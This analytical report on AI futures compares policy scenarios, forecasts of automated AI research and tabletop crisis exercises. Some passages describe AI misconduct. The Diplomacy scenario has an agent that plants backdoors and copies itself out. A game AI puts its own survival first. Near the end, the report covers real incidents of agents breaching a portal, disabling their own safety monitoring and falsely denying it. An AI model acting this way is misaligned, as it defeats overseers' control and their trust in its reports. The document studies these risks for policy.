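| Big AI | Three American companies dominate | Growth with rising unemployment; or companies that can defy governments | The EU weakens its data rules after the companies threaten to withdraw (from late 2027) |
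| Diplomacy | An AI escapes and frightens governments | A licensing treaty; or an unstable pause | America and China restrict releases but not research (2029) |
| Arms Race | America and China run state-backed projects | War over Taiwan; or three wary blocs | America refuses China's offer of a pause (July 2028) |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | Abundance under AI management; or an AI takeover | A Chinese company publishes the weights of superintelligent models (early 2029) |

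In the Plateau scenario, progress stalls by late 2026. This did not happen, but a later stall would raise much the same questions. Even this scenario involves considerable upheaval. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* concludes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because AI that already exists can change work and culture. It also concludes that many people underestimate how strongly societies might resist.

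Who makes the important decisions depends on the scenario. The European Union has no say in the *AI 2027* vote, but in Big AI it chooses whether to stand up to the companies, and in one ending of Arms Race it helps enforce a truce. A European official who had read only *AI 2027* might reasonably conclude that there was nothing for the EU to do.

### Working through Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a cautious American company publishes research in 2026 showing that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but politicians take little notice. In September 2027, after months of tests, a US government centre approves the release of Nova, an agent made by the leading company, FrontierAI. Nobody has noticed that Nova planted backdoors in FrontierAI's systems while helping engineers improve their security.

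Demand for Nova is so high that FrontierAI runs it on other firms' less secure servers. When a user keeps telling it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency, Nova finds one of its own back doors and copies itself to rented computers. The copies make about $140,000, mainly from scams and theft, before FrontierAI and the US military's Cyber Command shut them down.

This small crime prompts governments to act, which the research papers had not done. At a summit in early 2028, they agree to fund alignment research and start planning an international monitoring agency, though the plans stay vague. In February 2029 the cautious company, EthosAI, announces that it can't safely release its newest model. It asks America and China to ban more capable models, including those that companies use only in-house. The two leaders restrict public releases instead, because they are too afraid of falling behind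 to stop their research and the technology for checking on each other isn't ready.

Both endings follow from this deal. In Licensed Utopia, FrontierAI finds a reliable way to detect deception in October 2029, and within six months researchers have a general method for preventing AIs from scheming. By late 2031, America, China, the EU and dozens of other countries have signed a treaty. It lets licensed companies build models up to a capability threshold, which the members review every year and can raise by a supermajority. The companies pay a 25 percent tax, which the members divide according to population and need. A few firms become very powerful, but people keep control of AI.

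In Unstable Pause, the newest models no longer reason in readable text. The restriction on releases also prevents university researchers and safety institutes outside America from studying them, and alignment falls behind. By mid-2031 FrontierAI can run tens of thousands of AI scientists at about fifty times human speed, and the American president permits a twelve-month trial in secure government data centres. China follows within days, and generals on both sides treat the trials as a race.

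These endings diverge mostly because alignment research succeeds in one and fails in the other, not because of a vote. No president can simply decide that outcome, but governments could have improved the odds by letting trusted outside scientists study the unreleased models. Safety experts raise this idea in Unstable Pause, and the American government resists it. If the working group that began studying inspection in 2026 had produced usable equipment by 2029, the two leaders might also have been able to pause research. If there was a decisive mistake, it could have been setting the group's budget too low three years before the deal.

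### Policies that hold up in all five

In *AI Preparedness*, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues used the five scenarios to compare more than forty policies for Europe and kept twenty. Evaluators judged how urgent, politically realistic and hard to carry out each policy was, and how well it would work in each scenario.

The Centre for Future Generations rates six of the twenty measures as very urgent. One is to hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay. In a plateau, they could help public services choose and install AI, and in a take-off, they could tell ministers what was happening while there was still time to act. Another is to use AI to defend hospitals, power grids and other essential services, because automated hacking is a danger in nearly all of the scenarios. The list also includes research on AI safety and on making models harder to misuse.

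The remaining two proposals are a unified European capital market and special zones for building data centres. CFG considers the capital market critical in Big AI and Arms Race and essential in Take-off, but less urgent in the Plateau. The proposals are "robust" in the sense that they are meant to strengthen Europe in every scenario, but a Europe with better access to capital would still be helpless in the ending where AIs take over.

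Oddly, the equipment for verifying agreements, also among the twenty policies, comes under long-term positioning rather than immediate actions. In Arms Race, America rejects a pause because it has no reliable way to check China's compliance. In Diplomacy, the same gap is one reason the deal leaves out research. There is a good case for starting with this equipment, since it could change the course of two of the five scenarios and takes years to prepare.

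Looking for policies that do fairly well in every scenario also tends to exclude those that do extremely well in only one. Suppose one policy is worth 2 points in every scenario, and another is worth 20 in Take-off and nothing in the others. The second is the better choice if Take-off has more than a 10 percent chance. CFG gives no probabilities, so its method can't show which policy is better. Someone who thinks a take-off is likely should keep the policies on CFG's list and add others that would do well in that scenario.

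The British government plans in a similar way. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives officials a set of scenarios to test their policies against. The Global Government Forum reports that there are five, ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off.

### What would tell the views apart

Gradual disempowerment could follow a successful company board vote, so evidence for one is not always evidence against the other. But some observations would favour one view over the rest.

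| Observation | A late decision settles the outcome | People lose influence gradually | AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes AI research three times faster | The speedup keeps growing, within months | Either result is possible | The speedup levels off as other limits take over |
| AI spreads through business and government | Most of this comes after the decision | People lose bargaining power even where AI does as it is told | It takes decades in important fields, and people keep real control |
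| A serious AI accident | It may never come, because a dangerous AI hides | Reforms follow, and competition wears them away | Reforms follow, and accidents become rarer |

Makrehchi suggests five tests of whether AI is still developing like an ordinary technology. One is whether simple trends still predict model performance, but this does little to distinguish between the views, because a smooth trend can also lead to an intelligence explosion. Another is whether schools, law and the labour market adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. That would be good evidence about the wider economy but would arrive too late for anyone in the position of OpenBrain's committee.

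The more useful tests are whether AI improves its own training without human oversight, and whether computing power, energy and data still limit it. CFG's threshold of a threefold speedup is a rough point at which to start checking. OpenBrain reaches about that level in January 2027, nine months before the vote. If a real company reached it and its research kept accelerating through the next two or three models, that would seriously challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the speedup stayed near three for a couple of years, there would be much less reason to plan around one late decision.

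Gradual disempowerment needs a different test, because it could happen whether AI progress is fast or slow. The test is whether people can still change how things are run in places where AI works as intended and does much of the work. If a country automated most of its government and later took back some of those powers without severe hardship, that would be good evidence that the process is reversible. Several failed attempts would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

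Outsiders can observe much of this themselves, but a research speedup happens inside a company. To see it in time, governments would need something like the audited disclosures Lifland proposes. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty, so the two camps have reason to ask for similar information, at least on this point.

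## How much time is left before AI research is automated

In the autumn of 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, the outside organization METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Until then, AI had seemed to be advancing more slowly than in the scenario *AI 2027*. Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI research would be automated in 2027.

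### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each of the scenario's numerical predictions a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Averaged by category, the pace was about 0.65. Across individual predictions, the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84, but they consider these figures a worse guide.

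| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| AI completes steadily longer coding tasks | On pace with the team's model, but at 0.66 of the pace on a graph the team had published with an error |
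| Companies train much larger models | Probably none was much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
| AI speeds up AI research | At the end of 2025, the speedup was about what the team had originally assumed for the start of the scenario |

The research speedup matters more to the window for intervention than the other predictions do. The blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the team's own estimate, AI was adding only 17 percent of the speedup that the scenario had predicted by then. The 65 percent came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A member of the team replied that the AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

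In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in one year. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which shifted the transition to mid-2028 through mid-2030. As more data came in, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent in July 2026 and to between 70 and 90 percent in August.

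### Nineteen months of changing dates

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Astral Codex Ten reported in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The blog suggested treating the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that progress would be even faster.

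Most later forecasts concern the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It comes before SAR, which can do all of the research. The dates below are medians unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo: 2028. Others on the team: later in the 2020s or early 2030s |
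| July 2025 | Superhuman coder | A year and a half later than before |
| January 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | Both about 1.5 years sooner than in January |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: November 2027. Halstead: January 2029. Lifland: January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: 50 percent chance before 2029 |
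| November 2026 | SAR | All authors: probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65 percent chance before 2028, depending on the author |

The April 2026 change came partly from data and partly from judgement. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, according to the AI Futures Project. He also reduced the task length required for an AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

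*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains another method the team had by August. They estimate how many times faster AI makes a programmer's work, subtract 1, and assume that the result keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speedup needed for an AC at 20. The result then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

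The forecasts depend heavily on the starting figure for how much AI speeds up work, and the evidence for it was poor. An experiment by METR found a speedup factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup factor at 4. The forecast ranges were therefore wide. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an AC before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of one after October 2070.

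Three months later, Lifland thought SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. That is a very large change for an experienced forecaster to make so quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names METR's report as the biggest reason for it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) counts roughly 15 interviews. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had full control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information.

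Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. The published part of the evidence is an index combining the results of many tests, which had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29 a year, as the Chinese news site ifeng reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR's main estimate of the speedup is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

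That interval leaves out some of the larger uncertainties. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica points out that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic had also made rather slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

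The tests mostly have clear answers, and AI has become unusually good at such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle tasks about 20 times longer when the results are cheap and easy to check than it can in METR's usual set of tasks. An index built from checkable tasks could therefore accelerate while AI improves much more slowly at the parts of research that are harder to measure, such as choosing which question to study.

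METR was confident that Anthropic's faster pace had not come from a quicker increase in computing power for training. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed case against training compute as the explanation. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw everything might still disagree.

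Still, there are reasons to give METR some trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and wrote that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion. And Anthropic's private estimate in August, which Brinsa describes, was already just below a factor of two.

### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much of the acceleration came from AI, since only that part can compound as AI improves. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the increase in METR's main estimate, which is 1.9 times the historical rate, gives about the same figure.

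They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison depends on how research speed is converted into overall progress. Under the scenario's rule of thumb that algorithms supply half of all progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires an R&D multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be roughly on the scenario's schedule under that rule. Both results are far from February's figure of 17 percent.

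The speedup also surprised the forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But if the true overall pace is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share is about 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt expected.

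To double the pace of AI progress, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments grow at their old rate, the researchers' speedup has to be the square of the methods' speedup, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra estimates that researchers need a speedup of about ten times.

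In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster. The polls seem to support the calculation, but METR treats them as very loose evidence and warned in its May review that people find it hard to estimate their own speedup.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
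| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the team's model and keep only the runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods use data from the same company, so they could easily all be wrong for the same reason. The February date is the shakiest. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than one run in 25 had such a high speedup, so filtering means discarding nearly all of the runs and trusting the rest. That is sensible if the model works but had the wrong settings. If the model leaves out something important, a run could match the November speedup by luck and still be badly wrong about the spring. The team looked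 for the cause of its error but could not reach a strong conclusion. When the team also required runs to have a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

The team assumes for all its dates that nobody deliberately slows down, though even a 60–90-day wait after every new model would delay SAR by only about two months. If SAR does arrive in 2027, the treaty in *AI 2040* and its inspection equipment will come too late. The remaining options would mostly be domestic measures and voluntary action by a leading company. This is why Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

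### Tadepalli's case for more time

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings and wrote an explainer showing how AI could account for the acceleration. Two weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli was much less comfortable with the findings.

Part of the objection is that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, and superintelligence requires more than that. The AI Futures Project treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more research of the same kind. People who expect superintelligence later often think this step needs things from outside the laboratory, such as data on how people do other jobs. An AI researcher can test a coding method in an afternoon, but even a very talented one can't immediately find out whether a business strategy works over five years. Tadepalli finds this view plausible but is not sure of it, and notes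 that METR's report contains no evidence for or against it.

Tadepalli's other main argument is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training finished models, but not in the computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers have more ideas would have good reason to buy them more experiments. Under Greenblatt's model of AI research, if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. That is about a quarter of the acceleration METR found. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli assumes that experiments grow in proportion to AI's help and concludes that AI's direct share falls below 50 percent.

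Anthropic has the money for this. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that figure covers everything the company runs, including its service to customers, so it doesn't show whether experiments grew faster than usual after October 2025.

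One could also credit AI with the extra experiments, since it made them worth buying. That is a fair account of the past year, but the distinction between AI's own work and the experiments matters for the next one, because a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds but has to wait for chips and power. If much of the progress came from the experiments, future progress will depend more on how quickly the company can add data centres, and a cap on computing power for research would slow it more effectively.

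Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers close to ten times faster. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If each researcher worked seven times as fast, progress would be about 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). Anthropic would then rather lose 91 percent of its computing power for experiments than give up its best AI. By a similar calculation, it would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up that AI.

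OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its people. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times per researcher, which would make overall progress 10 to 12 percent faster.

These answers are probably more reliable than those from a poll that asks people how many times faster they feel, because the question makes people think about what they would give up. However, GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant, so the comparison leaves out its contribution. OpenAI may also get less out of AI than Anthropic does. Tadepalli accepts that the real speedup is higher than 1.3, but not that it is close to seven.

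Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence against the idea that AI-assisted research already decides which company is ahead. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it among the leaders by mid-2026 because its internal models seemed weaker, but it then caught up on public tests with its Gemini 4 models. However, a company can catch up in released products while its internal models remain behind, and METR examined internal models at Anthropic.

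### Who changed their minds in November

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, shifted his views further than the AI Futures Project did. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Progress in mathematics is a different kind of evidence from METR's, though proofs, like METR's tasks, are easy to check.

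Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks some people are overreacting and that others should have believed the companies' own statements months earlier. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration might have begun, but that it was too early to tell because the main evidence was a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. By November, he was extrapolating Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

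The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, 14 years away, but also about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. A government that planned only for 2040 would be ignoring that risk.

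The reverse mistake is to make plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, which Mowshowitz warns against. When a process feeds on itself, a small error in estimating today's rate of acceleration produces a large error in the predicted date, and METR's estimates of that rate range widely, from 1.3 to 3.

### What to measure in 2027

The next year should settle much of this if measurement continues. If AI is driving the acceleration and keeps getting better at research, Anthropic's index should rise by clearly more than 29 points over the year. If the rise falls back to 15 or 20 points, the past year was probably a burst. Another rise of 29 points would be harder to interpret, because by Cotra's reasoning AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace constant.

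In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing power, how much of their research AI does and how well they oversee it. If the figures on computing power separated experiments from other uses, they would provide a direct test of Tadepalli's explanation. If the pace stayed high while computing power for experiments grew no faster than it did before October 2025, AI's labour would have to be the main cause.

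Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead most of the work by the middle of 2027. The 26 percent figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be more credible if outside evaluators repeated the measurement. It would be more credible still if Anthropic's researchers also answered OpenAI's question about what they would give up, but with having no AI at all as the comparison.

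METR could also repeat its study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A similar acceleration at all three companies would make it unlikely that Anthropic had merely recovered from a slow year. If only Anthropic had sped up, METR could check whether it had used AI better or just paid for more experiments.

None of this would show how long the step from SAR to TED-AI takes. Learning that would require tracking AI's progress at work outside AI research where results take months and nobody can score them automatically, such as running a business or managing a long scientific project. If AI improved at such work as quickly as it does at coding, Tadepalli's strongest reason for expecting more time would disappear. If it fell further behind even as AI research sped up, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher for years before it had anything that could replace most office workers.

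## Whether decision-makers would recognise the moment and act

A decision point matters only if somebody notices it, has the power to act and is willing to. For most of *AI 2027*, nobody meets all three conditions. OpenBrain's safety researchers see the danger and want to stop, but they lack the authority to order it. The company's leaders have that authority and have heard the same evidence, but they carry on. Congress could pass a law, but its members know almost nothing about what is happening.

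The conditions also tend to conflict. Evidence strong enough to convince a reluctant president is likely to arrive late, and the people who see it first usually work for a company that would lose by acting on it. Nobody has yet faced a decision quite like OpenBrain's, so the best evidence of how people would behave comes from games in which they role-play it and from smaller decisions that companies and governments made about AI in 2026.

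### The exercises and their rules

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which grew out of a role-playing exercise by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and its creators have not managed to make a much shorter version work.

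RAND has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Three RAND reports cover 20 of these simulations. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players face a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), they face a race to AGI between China and an American company. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the crisis starts with an escaped virus that AI helped to create.

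| Exercise | Games | Players | Pace | What the rules settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | 8–14 per game | Half-hour rounds, each covering a few months | AI improves as fast as in *AI 2027* unless players stop it, and dice set its values |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8–12, in four teams | Two years per turn | Each team gets two policy actions per turn, and dice decide whether the final AI is safe |
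| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all, of whom 17 were current or former officials | Two turns, a week apart | The rogue AI spreads whatever the players advise |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 per game | Two turns | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, then an American company says it has AGI |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | One unfolding crisis | The virus causes a pandemic, and others race to copy the weapon |

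A dozen people took part in Adler's game. One played the US President, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Its character, chosen by dice, wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

In some of the AI Futures Project's games, the governments never notice that superintelligence is coming. This is rather worrying, because the players all know the game is about AI, whereas a real president would also have a budget and an election to think about. But the rules make it hard for governments to keep up. The game starts about nine months before superintelligence is due, so officials get only a handful of rounds to notice it.

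One player reported very different results from two special versions of the game. In the first, the American government was unusually alarmed and competent. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, only China's government was unusually alarmed and competent, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and nothing to offer an America that didn't share its fears, and it couldn't win over economic partners such as Brazil. American companies' safety tests also failed to show that the AI was seeking power, because they mostly looked for blatant misconduct. These were single games, but the second illustrates how a government can see the danger, want to act and still be too weak to change the outcome.

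### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising gives governments much more time. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses its policies and research, openly or in secret, before it knows what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice.

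Governments in these games were mostly slow and reactive. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were pursuing AI that would transform society. American teams spent much of their time on elections. Governments that took strong action on safety early in the game sometimes turned to other goals later.

The company teams talked a great deal about safety, particularly to governments, but often neglected it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever chose to wait. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, so ignorance doesn't explain this.

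The game's rules explain some of these results, including much of why government teams fall behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments take the initiative. They limited each team to two policy actions per turn to make attention scarce. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though that pace turned out to be fairly accurate.

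The refusal to wait is stronger evidence, because the rules allowed waiting. However, the teams had victory conditions to meet and the game was nearly over. Players also faced no real-world consequences for deploying an unsafe AI, whereas a real chief executive would face consequences that could include human extinction. But a chief executive would also have investors and a fortune at stake, which might make waiting harder.

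The games also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The three facilitators who ran the game also helped design it and wrote about it, and they have written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They list games for students and think tanks, four for AI companies and two for insurers. They list none for a government department, although one may be among the three groups they call "other". The games are much better evidence about people who already think about AI risk than about ministers.

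Some teams did hold back earlier in the game. Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this is less realistic. In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not.

Recognising the moment can also make things worse. In quite a few games, the losing side realised its rival was about to succeed and attacked to prevent it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war as they ran more games, and came to think that the sides need to agree beforehand that the winner will let the others govern themselves.

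### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's players were closer to the real decision-makers. They played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers, and some had held such jobs.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players considered an attack by China an act of war, and would have prepared for further Chinese moves around Taiwan. They would have wanted a broad coalition that included China if the attackers were terrorists, and would have needed China's immediate help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so most of their response depended on identifying the attacker. They found a few measures that made sense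 whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening defences for essential services.

In the second turn, the players learned that AI agents were behind the attack and had begun taking over factories, but they found that they could do very little about it. They had no list of which systems to disconnect first and doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown at all. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign. A president could have every legal power needed and still lack the practical means to shut the systems down. In one game, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would use to organise the response.

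The scenario gives players a visible disaster and a definite answer about its cause, neither of which *AI 2027* provides. The second turn happens regardless of what they advised in the first, so the exercise can't show whether acting sooner would have helped. Smith and colleagues use it to find out what officials would wish they had prepared, and it seems well suited to that.

*Two Moonshots* is closer to the ambiguity of *AI 2027*. Players had to judge whether China could really reach AGI in 12 months, and then whether an American company that wanted government support was right that it had reached AGI. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how they weighed the dangers. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an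 understanding with China.

If people can draw opposite conclusions from the same briefing, the choice of advisers may matter more than the briefing. A president appoints most of them long before the crisis, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

Even after a disaster, players in Viral Uplift still had to decide whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made an existing one worse, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people misusing them. According to Shenk and colleagues, the players did agree that they most needed better biological surveillance and early warning.

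### Withholding a model that could hack

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the most encouraging of the year's real decisions. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

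In this case, the people who had the evidence also controlled the product, so they could act without persuading anyone else. Hacking ability is also fairly easy to recognise, since a tester can ask a model to break into a computer and see whether it succeeds. But outsiders were still debating the size of the leap two months later. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

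Anthropic did what no team in Intelligence Rising would do at the end of a game, but it gave up much less than those teams would have. It delayed general access to this class of model by about two months, and a company can hold back a product without slowing its research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also withholds Agent-2 from the public and uses it to speed up its research. The April decision is good evidence that a company will restrict a product when tests show an obvious danger, but much weaker evidence that it would stop using its best AI researcher because of a suspicion.

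### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

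The harm was small, but a delay like this could use up most of the window in a fast scenario. At OpenBrain's speed in June 2027, three months would be enough for two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic research. A government should also find it easier to discover an incident on its own system, as this one was, than one inside a company's research cluster.

Once Australia knew, it could tighten its own rules, but it had no power to stop OpenAI training a model in America. Most governments are in the same position. Faster reporting would help them protect their hospitals and power grids, but they would still depend on the US government or the company to halt research.

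OpenAI has since become more open about such incidents. By 16 October, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Publishing these cases helps outsiders look for patterns, but it could also get people so used to them that a more serious one seems routine.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

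OpenAI described two further cases on 20 October that come closest to the ambiguous evidence in *AI 2027*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, or trying too hard to finish a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

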